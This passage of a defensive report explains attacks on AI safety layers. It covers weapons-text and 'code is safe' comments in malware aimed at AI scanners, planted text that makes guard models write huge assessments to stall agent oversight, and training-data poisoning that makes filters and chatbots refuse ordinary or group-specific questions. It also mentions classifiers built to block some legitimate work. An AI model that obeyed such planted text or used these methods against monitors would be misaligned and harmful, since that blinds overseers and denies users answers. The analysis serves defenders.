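| Retrieving more documents | From 5 to 10 documents, success fell from 66 to 51% on Llama 2 7B and from 39 to 26% on Vicuna 7B | Success rose |
| Removing exact duplicates | Not tested | No effect with one text per question |
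| Flagging improbable wording | Planted texts stood out clearly | Planted texts stood out |

Rephrasing works against the optimised text because the attacker tuned that text to one exact wording of the question. The search still retrieved the planted document for most rephrased questions, but the model usually answered anyway. MutedRAG's instruction doesn't depend on the question's wording. Even without an attack, rephrasing left between 5 and 14 per cent of previously answered questions unanswered, although a similar share of previously unanswered ones now got an answer. In one case, the rephrasing program translated a question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and Llama 2 treated it as a question about Passover.

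Retrieving more documents dilutes a single planted text with genuine ones. Suo and colleagues planted hundreds or thousands of texts, so a wider search may also have retrieved planted texts meant for similar questions. If so, this defence could still work against an attacker who can post only once or twice.

Filtering out documents with improbable wording looks more promising here than it did for guard models, because the software can drop one strange document and answer from the rest. On perplexity, the standard measure of improbability, the optimised documents averaged 291 and ordinary ones 16. However, Shafran and colleagues note that plain instructions don't have unusual perplexity, and Suo and colleagues expect that a language model could make their texts read more naturally. The filter might also drop genuine documents with odd wording that a help desk needs, such as parts lists or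 error logs.

Training the model to ignore instructions in retrieved documents is a more direct defence against the plain-instruction attack. Shafran and colleagues tested two such methods on 20 questions. StruQ cut the success rate of plain instructions on Llama 3 8B from 55 to 15 per cent, but the rate for optimised texts rose from 35 to 40 per cent. SecAlign, which also trains the model to avoid the answers an attacker wants, reduced both rates to 5 per cent. Its developers warn that a model trained this way may also ignore some legitimate instructions.

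When none of this produces an answer, the software can at least avoid misleading the user. Olejnik recommends recording a stopped check as "assessment incomplete" and running it again by another route. A clinic's assistant could likewise tell the patient that the search failed and give them a number to call, instead of reporting that no information exists.

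## Malware that makes AI scanners refuse to read it

Security firms now use language models to help inspect suspicious programs, so the models have to read text that attackers wrote. In 2026, researchers found malware containing text about nuclear or biological weapons, which the attackers had apparently added to make models refuse to read further.

### From a refusal to an infected computer

Code can contain comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program. A forbidden request in a comment therefore doesn't affect what the malware does, but a language model reads the comment along with the code and may treat it as a request to itself.

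Suppose a company checks all outside software before its developers may install it. A program sends each file to a model for a one-word verdict, "malicious" or "clean", and blocks the file only if the answer contains "malicious". When a malicious file includes a comment about weapons, the model replies that it can't help with weapons. The reply doesn't contain "malicious", so the program releases the file.

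Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*, a security firm's history of one family of malware, distinguishes a model's refusal to read a file from a second failure, in which text in the file causes the model to report that the file is clean. The company running the scanner could prevent the first failure, but not the second, by releasing only files that the model calls clean. Either failure harms the developers who trusted the scanner, and also harms their customers if the malware steals the developers' passwords or alters their products.

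### The Python packages

PyPI is the public library from which Python programmers download packages of ready-made code. On 7 June 2026, the security firm Socket reported 37 malicious files in 19 PyPI packages, according to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* added 23 more the next day. Some were infected versions of real packages that scientists use, for example to work with data on patients' symptoms. Others had names that looked like misspellings of popular packages or like tools for AI developers.

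The malware, called Hades, searches developers' computers and automated build systems for passwords and access keys. Attackers can use the stolen keys to publish more infected packages under the victim's name. StepSecurity, another firm that analysed the packages, found that the malware keeps checking a stolen GitHub key and tries to delete the victim's files if the key stops working. A victim who sensibly cancels the key could therefore lose their files.

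The main file starts with a long comment, followed by scrambled code. According to Socket, the comment contains fake system instructions, which imitate an operator's orders to a model, and material meant to trigger a safety refusal. StepSecurity describes the comment as an order to ignore the code and report that the package is safe. Both descriptions may be right, but the aims conflict, because a model that refuses won't write the false report. Either outcome helps the attacker if the scanner releases files without a verdict. If the scanner sends refusals to a person instead, the weapons text meant to trigger a refusal draws attention to a file that the false instructions alone might have got past the scanner.

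It is unclear who made these packages. Zscaler links earlier versions to a group called TeamPCP, but the group published the malware's source code on 12 May, so anyone could have adapted it.

### The script aimed at Ukraine

The second case involves a Russia-aligned group known as UAC-0099. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) reported on 31 August that the security firm ESET had found a similar comment in a script by the group. UAC-0099 usually targets transport and energy organisations. In earlier operations it broke into networks and passed suitable targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

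ESET found the script in the early stages of an attack on an unnamed target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program unique to this group that downloads more malware. One comment in it is a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and considers it a very simple form of prompt injection.

ESET infers that the group thought the target's defences might include an AI system. This is plausible, since the same group has checked whether victims' computers were running well-known analysis tools. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the attackers may have included it in case it helped, without knowing what software the target used.

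### Did the trick fool anyone?

Neither discovery shows that the trick worked. The title *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) presents it as a success, but Socket says only that the comment "appears designed" for AI analysis and could cause a weak system to refuse. ESET calls its case an attempt and names no scanner that failed.

Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that the company quarantined six of the Python packages within 30 minutes of their publication. The attackers had uploaded all six with Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, which is an odd choice for Python packages. A scanner can detect this without reading the comment.

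Socket also shows its AI scanner correctly identifying a malicious package, but that package contained only a loader, a small program that looks for the main file elsewhere on the computer. The weapons text was in the main file, so the scanner never had to read it. The detection therefore doesn't show that the text failed to stop the scanner, a possibility that a reader raised in a comment on *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026).

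These cases can't show how often the trick works, because researchers can report only the malware they find. If a decoy succeeded and no other check caught the file, the malware might remain unknown.

### What Cloudflare measured

The closest large experiment (Cloudflare, 2026) tested comments that claim the code is safe, rather than comments that provoke a refusal. Cloudflare runs small programs called Workers for its customers and uses language models to look for abuse. In March 2026, its researchers found a script with thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless.

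The researchers inserted similar notices at random places in 100 scripts they already knew were malicious or abusive, mostly for phishing or relaying internet traffic. They made 18,400 requests asking seven unnamed models to judge the scripts, including three flagship models and four cheaper, faster ones.

Adding 20 notices barely changed the average detection rate across the seven models, from 68 per cent to 67, while adding 1,000 raised it to 75. Individual models varied widely. One of the cheaper models detected 90 per cent of the scripts without notices but only 67 per cent with 20. Another's rate rose from 65 per cent without notices to 75 with 20 and 91 with 1,000, because it treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. None of the flagship models did worse with 20 or 1,000 notices than with none.

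One cheaper model's detection rate was 14 percentage points higher with 1,000 notices in Russian than with 1,000 in English.

Cloudflare concludes that notices work best when they make up less than 1 per cent of a file. The models detected 53 per cent of the scripts in that range, compared with 67 per cent of scripts without notices. When notices filled more than a quarter of the file, detection rose to 98 or 99 per cent. But file size probably explains most of this pattern. A few notices make up less than 1 per cent of a file only if the file is fairly large, and the models often missed malicious code in large files anyway.

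| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected without notices | Detected with 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

The 64 scripts larger than 100 KB had an average detection rate of about 51 per cent with no notices, close to the 53 per cent that Cloudflare attributes to the notices. Within each size group, adding 20 notices changed the rate by at most about 5 percentage points, except in the group with only three scripts.

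An attacker would therefore gain much more by burying the malicious code in a large amount of ordinary code. Whoever wrote a JavaScript package that ESET mentions may have had a similar idea. Its main file repeated a stock chatbot phrase of agreement tens of thousands of times, apparently so that the model would hit its limit on how much text it could read before it reached the malicious part.

Cloudflare's experiment used only malicious or abusive scripts, so it couldn't measure how often the models would flag harmless ones. A model that flagged every script with a comment addressed to an AI would score well, but it might also block harmless code in which a developer had left instructions for a coding assistant.

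The experiment provides less evidence about refusals. With 1,000 notices, two of the flagship models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. Cloudflare warns that an attacker could use this to disable an automated defence that blocks files only after a definite verdict. But it doesn't report how often the models refused, and the refusals came from the large number of reassuring comments, not from a forbidden subject.

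Nobody seems to have published a later test of how often current models refuse to inspect a file because it contains a weapons decoy. A useful test would add the same decoy to malicious and harmless files, count the refusals with and without it, and check what a complete scanner does with each refused file.

### Whether strict refusals are to blame

John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which investigates spyware, argues that strict refusals create blind spots that attackers can exploit. If a model reliably stops at a certain subject, an attacker can stop it by mentioning that subject. Attackers have more options when developers add more subjects that trigger refusals and when models consider less context before refusing.

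Defenders can run into refusals even without a decoy. Anthropic says the classifiers that look for dangerous cybersecurity work on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, are meant to allow the reverse engineering of malware, which means taking it apart to see how it works. But Anthropic also built in a "safety margin", wider than on earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It accepts that the classifiers will block some legitimate work as a result.

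The security firms put more of the blame on how companies use the models. ESET says that language models can't dependably separate trusted instructions from untrusted content, and that no single model should have sole authority to declare code safe. Juraj Janosik, who heads AI at the firm, told Help Net Security that some other checks may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model. ESET sells the kind of layered protection it recommends, but its argument is sound regardless. In the example of the company with the one-word verdict, one change to the release rule would have held back the file without altering the model.

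Operators can also make that change immediately, while only the developer can alter how a commercial model refuses. But refusals still do harm even with the change, because someone has to check every refused file by a slower method, and attackers can produce such files as fast as they can paste in a comment.

Developers could reduce this burden without giving dangerous answers. A scanner needs the model to describe the code, so the model could ignore the question about weapons and finish the inspection. The model couldn't safely answer everything inside a file, because people would then put real requests for weapons advice into files and ask for an "analysis". A separate classifier is harder to adjust this way if it can only stop the whole answer, as happened with Anthropic's test string.

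Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* takes a position between these two. It proposes auditable refusal policies for cybersecurity work, based on the content of a request, to help defenders while giving attackers less help. Such a policy would help against decoys only if it treated the analyst's request separately from the file's content. Irregular acknowledges that its framework may miss attackers who split a harmful task into several innocent-looking requests.

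### Getting a verdict on the file

Zscaler advises operators to escalate any file that a scanner refuses to analyse and never to clear it. A refusal can be evidence of malware, since a package for drawing graphs has no obvious reason to mention nuclear weapons. But it isn't proof, because a biology package may discuss dangerous organisms, and a program that tests content filters may contain forbidden requests on purpose. If scanners automatically banned every refused file, an attacker could also get someone else's harmless project banned by contributing a decoy comment to it.

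Cloudflare considers removing comments before the model reads the file a trivial but highly effective defence against misleading notices. It should also work against weapons decoys in comments, including both 2026 cases. Attackers could respond by moving the text into other parts of the file that the model reads, such as variable names, which Cloudflare suggests replacing with neutral ones. The operator should also keep the original file, because an ordinary text search can flag any file that contains a known decoy.

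Zscaler also recommends keeping a file's contents strictly separate from the scanner's instructions. This should make it harder for text in a file to trick the model into labeling the file clean. It may help less against refusals, because forbidden text can trigger a classifier wherever it appears.

Conventional analysis avoids the problem because it doesn't interpret comments as requests. Socket lists several methods that still work on the Hades file: searching for known patterns, measuring how random the text looks (scrambled code looks unusually random), and watching what the program tries to do. These methods can miss things too. Some of the Hades packages hid their trigger in compiled code, which a tool that reads only the Python source would not see. Another package left out the main file, so a rule that requires both the trigger and the main file could miss it. If these tools run alongside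 the model, each may catch what the other misses.

A developer could also offer security professionals a version of its model with fewer refusals. Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking high-risk work on Fable 5, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". Vetted access would let defenders do more with the model, but it might not stop decoys. A firm that analyses malware has no evident need for answers about nuclear weapons, so the developer would probably leave that refusal in place. A decoy comment about nuclear weapons could then still stop the scan.

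## Inputs that keep a guard model reasoning

A guard model can fail by giving its verdict too late, even if it never refuses to check anything. Attackers can cause this with text that makes the guard write an extremely long assessment, which also delays everyone else waiting for the same guard.

### Why agents wait for a guard

Until recently, a coding agent, which writes and runs programs for its user, usually asked the user before doing anything risky. Users got into the habit of saying yes, and those using Anthropic's coding agent approved 97 per cent of such requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid participants by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. They rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, and those who had already answered 50 or more requests rejected only about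 5 per cent. A guard model blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the guard the default for new sessions on several of its plans. OpenAI had released a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, in April. These guards check only some of an agent's actions. In an example from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran without review inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where they can do little damage. The reviewer checked the other 720 and rejected seven.

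While a guard checks an action, the agent can't take it until the verdict arrives. Unlike Llama Guard, many guards for agents first write an analysis that weighs the evidence for each risk on a list. Language models write one token at a time, so a longer analysis takes more time. Suppose a guard writes 50 tokens a second and needs 40 tokens for each point. It takes 2.4 seconds to assess an action that raises three points. If it finds nine kinds of risk with ten points under each, it has 90 points to write and takes 72 seconds.

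### Text laid out like a safety assessment

*From Shield to Target*, published in June 2026, describes how an attacker can prolong a guard's assessment. The attacker puts text where an agent is likely to read it, such as a web page or a file in a public code repository. When the agent proposes its next action, the guard reads this text along with the action. The text imitates the guard's own form of analysis and includes requests for more, which the guard follows by extending its assessment.

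Earlier attacks gave models unrelated work. *OverThink* (2025), which plants puzzles, found that three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a simple Sudoku, more than twice as many as on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But a guard's job is to judge an action, so it usually inspects a puzzle without solving it. In one comparison, six earlier methods made a guard's analysis at most 1.2 times as long. The comparison used only one guard, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers could only partly reproduce two of the methods because their code was not public.

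To find text that works, the attacker runs an openly available guard on their own computer. They look for the text *p* that maximises the average of

*L*(*c*, *p*),

where *c* is a situation in which an agent proposes an action and *L* is the length of the guard's analysis. In each round, a second language model reads the current texts and everything the guard wrote in response to them, then proposes five variants of each. The program tries the variants on the guard and keeps the five texts that produce the longest analyses, leaving out near-copies. In one test, the best text found this way produced an analysis of 59,182 characters. When the program kept only one text per round, the best result was 7,220, because a single bad change could derail the search.

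The researchers also measured a guard's internal activity while it was stuck. Attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text, was 9.6 times as strong as normal towards the headings the guard had just written, and uncertainty about each next token was half the normal level. They conclude that the guard had stopped weighing evidence and was filling in its own template, with each new heading prompting more template text.

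### How much longer the checks became

The attack text produced 13 to 63 times as many characters on eight models, which were the guard used in the search and seven others. The paper incorrectly reports these ratios as token counts and describes all eight as further models. On one set of test situations, the analysis became 59 times as long with DeepSeek-V3.2, 28 times with Claude 3.5 Haiku, 22 times with Gemini 3 Flash and 21 times with GPT-4o-mini.

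The attacker needed no access to any of these seven models. The text probably transfers better between guards than Shi and colleagues' altered pictures because it relies on guards' shared tendency to follow a set form of analysis.

The researchers then built four complete systems with agents and guards.

| System | Kind of agent | Average increase | Highest increase | What the highest figure measures |
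|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Coding agent | 25.9 times | 36.3 times | Reasoning tokens |
| LangGraph | Several agents working together | 8.0 times | 148 times | Time for one check |
| BrowserGym | Web shopping agent | 27.6 times | 131 times | Guard's time on one purchase |
| OSWorld | Desktop agent | Not given | 18 times | Tokens per action |

The paper describes all four peaks as delays, although two of them are token counts. The worst LangGraph check took 730.8 seconds, or more than 12 minutes, when it should have taken about five seconds. The average for LangGraph was much lower, so an attacker could not count on a delay that long every time.

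The researchers say that the guard's time on a typical coding task in OpenHands would rise from 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. They seem to have multiplied the normal time by the average increase in tokens, which assumes that time rises in proportion to tokens.

The OSWorld figure exaggerates what planted text can do. The guard in that test, ShieldAgent, had learned in training to stop after about 170 tokens, and the researchers had to force it to continue, which an outside attacker could not do. With the guard forced to continue, the time per action rose 14.4-fold, from 12.4 to 178.6 seconds. This suggests that training a guard to give short answers is a useful defence.

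### One slow check in a shared queue

Many agents may share one guard. Suppose it handles one request at a time, a check normally takes 5 seconds, and a request from a different customer arrives every 10 seconds, so nobody waits. Then customer A's agent opens a poisoned page, and its check takes 100 seconds. The last column shows what would happen if the guard stopped every check after 20 seconds.

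| Customer | Request arrives | Check starts | Wait | Wait with a 20-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| B | 10 s | 100 s | 90 s | 10 s |
| C | 20 s | 105 s | 85 s | 5 s |
| D | 30 s | 110 s | 80 s | 0 s |
| E | 40 s | 115 s | 75 s | 0 s |

Without the limit, the queue clears at 190 seconds. By then, 18 other customers have waited a total of 855 seconds, nine times the extra 95 seconds that A's check took. A busier guard would recover more slowly. If a request arrived every 6 seconds, 94 customers would wait a total of about 74 minutes.

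Customer A is an unwitting user, because A's agent passed the poisoned text to the guard. The customers waiting behind A are third parties too, but their agents never opened the page, so they would find nothing in their own records to explain the delay.

The researchers measured this effect in LangGraph, with four worker agents sharing a guard that took one request at a time. When one worker read the poisoned text, the others waited between 113 and 146 seconds and the system's output fell by 23.3 per cent. All four workers belonged to the same system, so it is an inference that separate customers would be affected in the same way. Large services also tend to run many checks at once, so one slow check would occupy only part of the guard's capacity. To cause similar delays, an attacker would need many agents to read the text at about the same time.

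A poisoned file in a popular code repository might slow the agents of every developer who works on the code until someone removes the file. Some systems pass one document to several agents, and the guard checks each agent separately. Producing a new variant of the text for another repository cost the researchers about seven cents.

### Filters and stronger guards

An operator could try to catch the text before the guard reads it. The researchers tested a ProtectAI filter that estimates the probability that a text is a prompt injection. It gave their texts a probability below 0.001, compared with 1.0 for classic injections. The filter seems to depend heavily on typical attack wording, as the test by Li and colleagues also suggested. The new texts read like an ordinary safety policy, so filters that look for improbable wording should miss them too.

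Using a more capable guard may not help either. The researchers say it makes the problem worse because a better model follows the planted form of analysis more faithfully, but their evidence is mixed. On the shopping site, the same text made checks 27.6 times slower with GPT-4o-mini but only 6.9 times slower with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that reasons before answering. DeepSeek-R1 may already write more about ordinary pages, which would make its increase look smaller. Comparing a weaker and a stronger version of the same model would be a fairer test.

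### What a limit can and can't do

The obvious defence is to stop the guard after a fixed number of tokens or seconds. If the guard reaches that limit without a verdict, the operator still has to choose between failing open and failing closed. The researchers tried both on ten shopping tasks with a 30-second limit.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Guard's tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 793 |
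| Attack, no limit | 4 of 10 | 31,203 |
| Attack, action allowed after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 2,409 |
| Attack, action blocked after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 5,644 |

With only ten tasks, differences of one or two could be chance, so what happened within the tasks is more informative. When the system failed open, ten checks timed out during one purchase, and the agent entered payment details and placed the order without a completed review. When it failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions. In LangGraph, the guard reached its token limit and let through malicious content that it would normally block.

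The researchers conclude that a limit only changes how the system fails. This is true for the customer whose agent read the page, but a limit can still protect the other customers. On the shopping site, it cut the guard's token use by 82 to 92 per cent. In the queue example, the 20-second limit reduces the total wait from 855 seconds to 15. The LangGraph guard's limit was high enough to let a check run for 12 minutes. A limit that is too low will sometimes cut off a genuine assessment of a complicated action, so the operator should base it on how long ordinary checks take.

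The operator could also send unfinished checks to a person. That avoids automatic approval or refusal, but the person may be slow to respond or may approve something dangerous. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

### Giving the guard less to read and write

Claude Code's guard avoids much of the problem because it doesn't write out its reasoning in most checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the guard first answers yes or no with a single token, and writes out its reasoning only if that answer is to block. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the first step wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the second step reduced this to 0.4 per cent.

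Anthropic also removes web pages, file contents and command results from the guard's input, so text planted in them can't reach the guard directly. But without them, the guard can't always tell what an action will affect. For example, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that the guard blocks some deletions when only an earlier command's output shows which files would be deleted. If the guard's answer is unreadable, Claude Code denies the action.

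According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer sees relevant results from the agent's tools, so planted text could reach it. The reviewer uses a low reasoning setting, which may keep its assessments short. When a check times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. *From Shield to Target* tested neither Codex nor Claude Code, because the researchers could not see what commercial guards write. They used OpenHands as a substitute because, they said, Claude Code also has the agent's own model assess risk. But Anthropic describes a separate guard that doesn't read the planted text, so the OpenHands figures are weak evidence about Claude Code.

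### Separate queues and budgets

Nobody seems to have tested whether separate queues for each customer would contain the attack, so what follows is inference. Separate queues would not be enough if the guard still handled one request at a time, because A's check, once started, would hold up everyone. The operator would also have to reserve some of the guard's capacity for each customer, or interrupt long checks to let others through. A's slow check would then delay only A's own agents. But reserved capacity sits idle when its customer isn't using it, which makes the service more expensive to run.

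A budget would limit each customer's total guard time, for example to 60 seconds in any ten minutes. This would stop an attacker from getting around the limit on single checks by making one customer's agents read many poisoned pages. Once customer A's budget ran out, A's actions would still have to go unchecked or stop, so the budget would protect only the other customers.

Neither measure would help much if the poisoned text were in a file that many customers' agents read, because all their queues would slow down together. The operator could then look for a document common to the slow checks and remove it from what the guard reads.

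## Poisoned training data that teaches a filter to refuse

Most of the attacks described so far end when someone deletes the planted text or picture. Poisoning a filter's training data can do more lasting damage, because the filter then rejects ordinary messages that contain nothing planted. Corrupting a hash list has a similar effect, but staff can fix the list by deleting the bad entry, which they can't do with a trained model.

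### Spam that gets other people's mail thrown away

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from messages already sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and an organisation might retrain it every week on everything its staff receive. An attacker can poison it just by sending spam. The organisation correctly labels these messages as spam, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. The filter then counts the words in them against later messages that contain those words.

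For each word, SpamBayes computes

score = *a* / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *b* is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 suggests spam.

Suppose a building firm's filter has learned from 100 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages. A contractor wants to stop the firm from seeing a bid by a competitor, Brightwell, so it sends the firm ten spam messages full of words the bid is likely to contain.

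| Word | Legitimate messages with it (of 100) | Spam with it before (of 100) | Score before | Spam with it after (of 110) | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightwell | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 10 | 0.82 |
| scaffolding | 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 10 | 0.69 |
| tender | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 11 | 0.50 |
| Thursday (not in the attack) | 20 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.19 |

The score of the competitor's name changes most because few legitimate messages contained it, so names of firms and people are easy targets. The real filter moves the scores of rare words toward neutral, then combines the most informative scores into one for the whole message. By default, it labels a message "spam" above 0.9 and "unsure" between 0.15 and 0.9.

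Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. They tested it on 20 real messages by adding 300 attack messages to a filter's training set of 5,000 other messages. (The paper gives the increase as 16 per cent, but it is 6 per cent.) When the attacker guessed 30 per cent of the words in the target message, the filter's classification changed for 12 of the 20 targets (60 per cent). A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90 per cent of the time.

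An attacker who doesn't know what mail the victim expects can use a dictionary attack. Adding a word to the attack doesn't affect the scores of other words, so the best plan is to include every word that legitimate mail might contain. The researchers tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words, but the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, worked better because they included slang and common misspellings. With about 100 of these attack messages in a training set of 10,000, or 1 per cent, SpamBayes misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. The victim may then switch the filter off, which would let spam through.

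The 1 per cent figure understates the attacker's share of the text, because each attack message was very long. When the Usenet attack made up 2 per cent of messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

Filters for network traffic have a similar weakness. Some systems detect worms, programs that spread from computer to computer, and automatically generate signatures, or patterns to block. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) showed that an attacker can make such a system block its own users' traffic. Nelson and colleagues describe the attack on one system, Autograph. The attacker first behaves suspiciously enough for Autograph to analyze its traffic, then sends traffic that looks like ordinary requests. Autograph then generates a signature that blocks the ordinary requests too.

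### Teaching a chatbot to make excuses

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which trains it on examples of requests and good answers. About 10,000 examples can be enough, and anonymous volunteers sometimes write them, so an attacker could contribute some.

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an over-refusal attack. The researchers took ordinary questions from a public collection, had GPT-3.5 explain why it could not answer each one, and saved the excuse as the correct answer. They then trained small open models on 52,000 examples, of which 1 to 10 per cent were poisoned. The models learned to invent excuses for questions they had not seen in training. One model, asked which American state produces the most pineapples, replied that it had no access to real-time information, which most users would take for a limitation of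 the product.

These excuses are hard to filter out by their wording. Their perplexity (improbability) averaged 3.68, compared with 3.90 for the original answers and 8.32 for a fixed apology used for every question.

The researchers also report that the attack barely affected standard test scores. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, a poisoned model scored 25.36 per cent and the clean one 25.39. But MMLU questions have four options, so even the clean model did no better than guessing. The result is therefore almost no evidence of whether a more capable model would keep its knowledge after the same poisoning.

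Zhang and colleagues tried poisoning two commercial models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In the simpler version, they supplied ten examples of safe requests answered with an apology. In the other, they supplied 20 examples and used a trigger, a feature of the request that the model learns to associate with refusing. The examples included requests with normal answers and requests that began with the trigger and were answered with an apology. The trigger was a polite sentence that would look ordinary in a prompt template.

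| Model | Safe requests refused, no trigger | Safe requests refused, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 12.5% |

The trigger sentence makes the attack more effective and should make it harder to find, since an operator who tests the model without it ought to get normal answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the model refused without the trigger, so it is unknown how well the refusals were confined to prompts that contained it. The attacker needs to get the sentence into the victim's template as well as the examples into the training data.

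They suggest that the attacker could be an insider, a company that fine-tunes models for others, or someone who offers a poisoned dataset for download. The paper mentions no other training data in these tests, so the poisoned examples may have been the entire set. If so, the results apply to an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning job, but perhaps not to one who slips a few examples into a large dataset. The attack mostly failed on GPT-4o despite this possible advantage.

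### Refusals aimed at a group

A trigger can also be something that users write anyway, such as a company's name or a topic. The attacker then needs no access to anyone's requests, and the filter refuses requests from anyone who mentions it.

In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) measured this with four targets: men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. When the target was men, the poisoned data paired questions about men with refusals, and the same questions about women or non-binary people with normal answers. The contrast teaches the model to refuse because of the group rather than the question.

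After training on 10,000 examples, 1,200 of them poisoned in this way, four open models refused 88 to 91 per cent of questions about the targets and about 2 per cent of questions about other topics. When 2 per cent of the data was poisoned, one of the models, Llama 2 7B, still refused 68 per cent of questions about the targets. The researchers measure the harm by demographic parity difference, the gap between groups in how often they get a positive response. If a model answers 32 per cent of questions about one group and 98 per cent about another, the difference is 66 percentage points.

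They then put poisoned models into working applications. A medical chatbot with 1 per cent of its data poisoned refused health questions from patients of a chosen ethnicity, which produced a difference of 23 points. In a system for screening job applications, a model that refused to summarise the CVs of one university's graduates produced a difference of 27 points. Those graduates lost out to people with otherwise identical CVs. They don't use the screening system themselves, so they would have no refusal message to complain about.

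The models went through the training data 100 times, compared with three in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. An operator who trained for a shorter time might get a weaker effect from the same poison. But in the main scenario the attacker trains an adapter, a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour, and publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face for other developers to download. The attacker can train for as long as they like and doesn't need to keep the share of poison low.

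### Filters that learn from new jailbreaks

Filters go out of date as people invent new jailbreaks, so some developers keep retraining them. In a method called Rapid Response, the operator finds a jailbreak that got past the filter, either by checking the chatbot's answers or through human review. Another language model rewrites the jailbreak in several ways, and the operator trains the filter on these rewrites, labelled unsafe, and on ordinary requests, labelled safe. According to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic uses this method in some of its safeguards.

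Anyone who can use the chatbot can therefore add to the filter's training data by sending a jailbreak that works. Huang and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with that access.

The operator checks that each submission is a real jailbreak, so an attacker who wants the filter to block legal questions submits a working jailbreak that contains a hidden instruction. The instruction applies only when a model is asked to produce variations. The checking model accepts the submission because it is a jailbreak. The rewriting model then follows the instruction and writes harmless legal questions, which enter the training data with the label "unsafe".

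The researchers simulated this with Llama Guard 4 as the filter and Google's Gemini models as the rewriters. The training set had 6,000 examples, half of them rewrites, and at most 1 per cent were poisoned. Reaching 1 per cent required planting 18 of the 900 jailbreaks the simulated operator had collected. Without poisoning, the filter blocked almost none of the harmless test questions.

| What the attacker targeted | Harmless requests of that kind blocked | Other harmless requests blocked |
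|---|---|---|
| Questions in HTML, the format of web pages | 100% | 0 to 0.3% in four other formats |
| Questions in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data | 100% | 0.1 to 7.7% in four other formats |
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0 to 23% in four other formats |
| One academic subject (average of five tests) | 77.8% | 4.7% on average in other subjects |
| The name "ChatGPT" | 95% | Under 12% for "Claude" or "Gemini" |

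The rate ranged from 47 per cent for school biology to 98 per cent for professional law. When the attacker targeted econometrics, the filter also began to block questions in related subjects.

Huang and colleagues argue that a narrow target makes the attack harder to notice. This is convincing for HTML, but less so for the academic subjects. If a service that normally blocks almost no harmless requests started blocking 4.7 per cent of them, its operators would notice.

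The attack on names could hurt people who have nothing to do with the service. If a widely used filter blocked every request that mentioned a particular company, customers could not ask the chatbot about that company's products, and the company might never learn why.

An attacker with the same access can also weaken the filter. The attacker takes harmless texts about, say, a famous fictional world, removes every reference to that world, and gets the edited texts into the training data labelled "unsafe". The filter learns that such references are a sign of safety, so the attacker can add them to later jailbreaks. In the worst case, the poisoned filter missed 96 per cent of the jailbreaks it should have caught.

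These results come from a simulation, and the attack depends on the rewriting model following a hidden instruction. The researchers used Gemini because its safety settings are adjustable, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to rewrite jailbreaks. A developer would probably use an internal model, which might be easier or harder to fool.

The study also doesn't show how well an attacker could poison a filter that learns from user reports. Anyone who can report a post could try to poison such a filter, and false reports can also get a post removed without any retraining. But a report normally adds one example, and staff may review it first, whereas Rapid Response turned each planted jailbreak into about three examples. The attack on SpamBayes is a closer comparison because that filter learns from messages its users mark as spam.

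### Testing an update before it goes live

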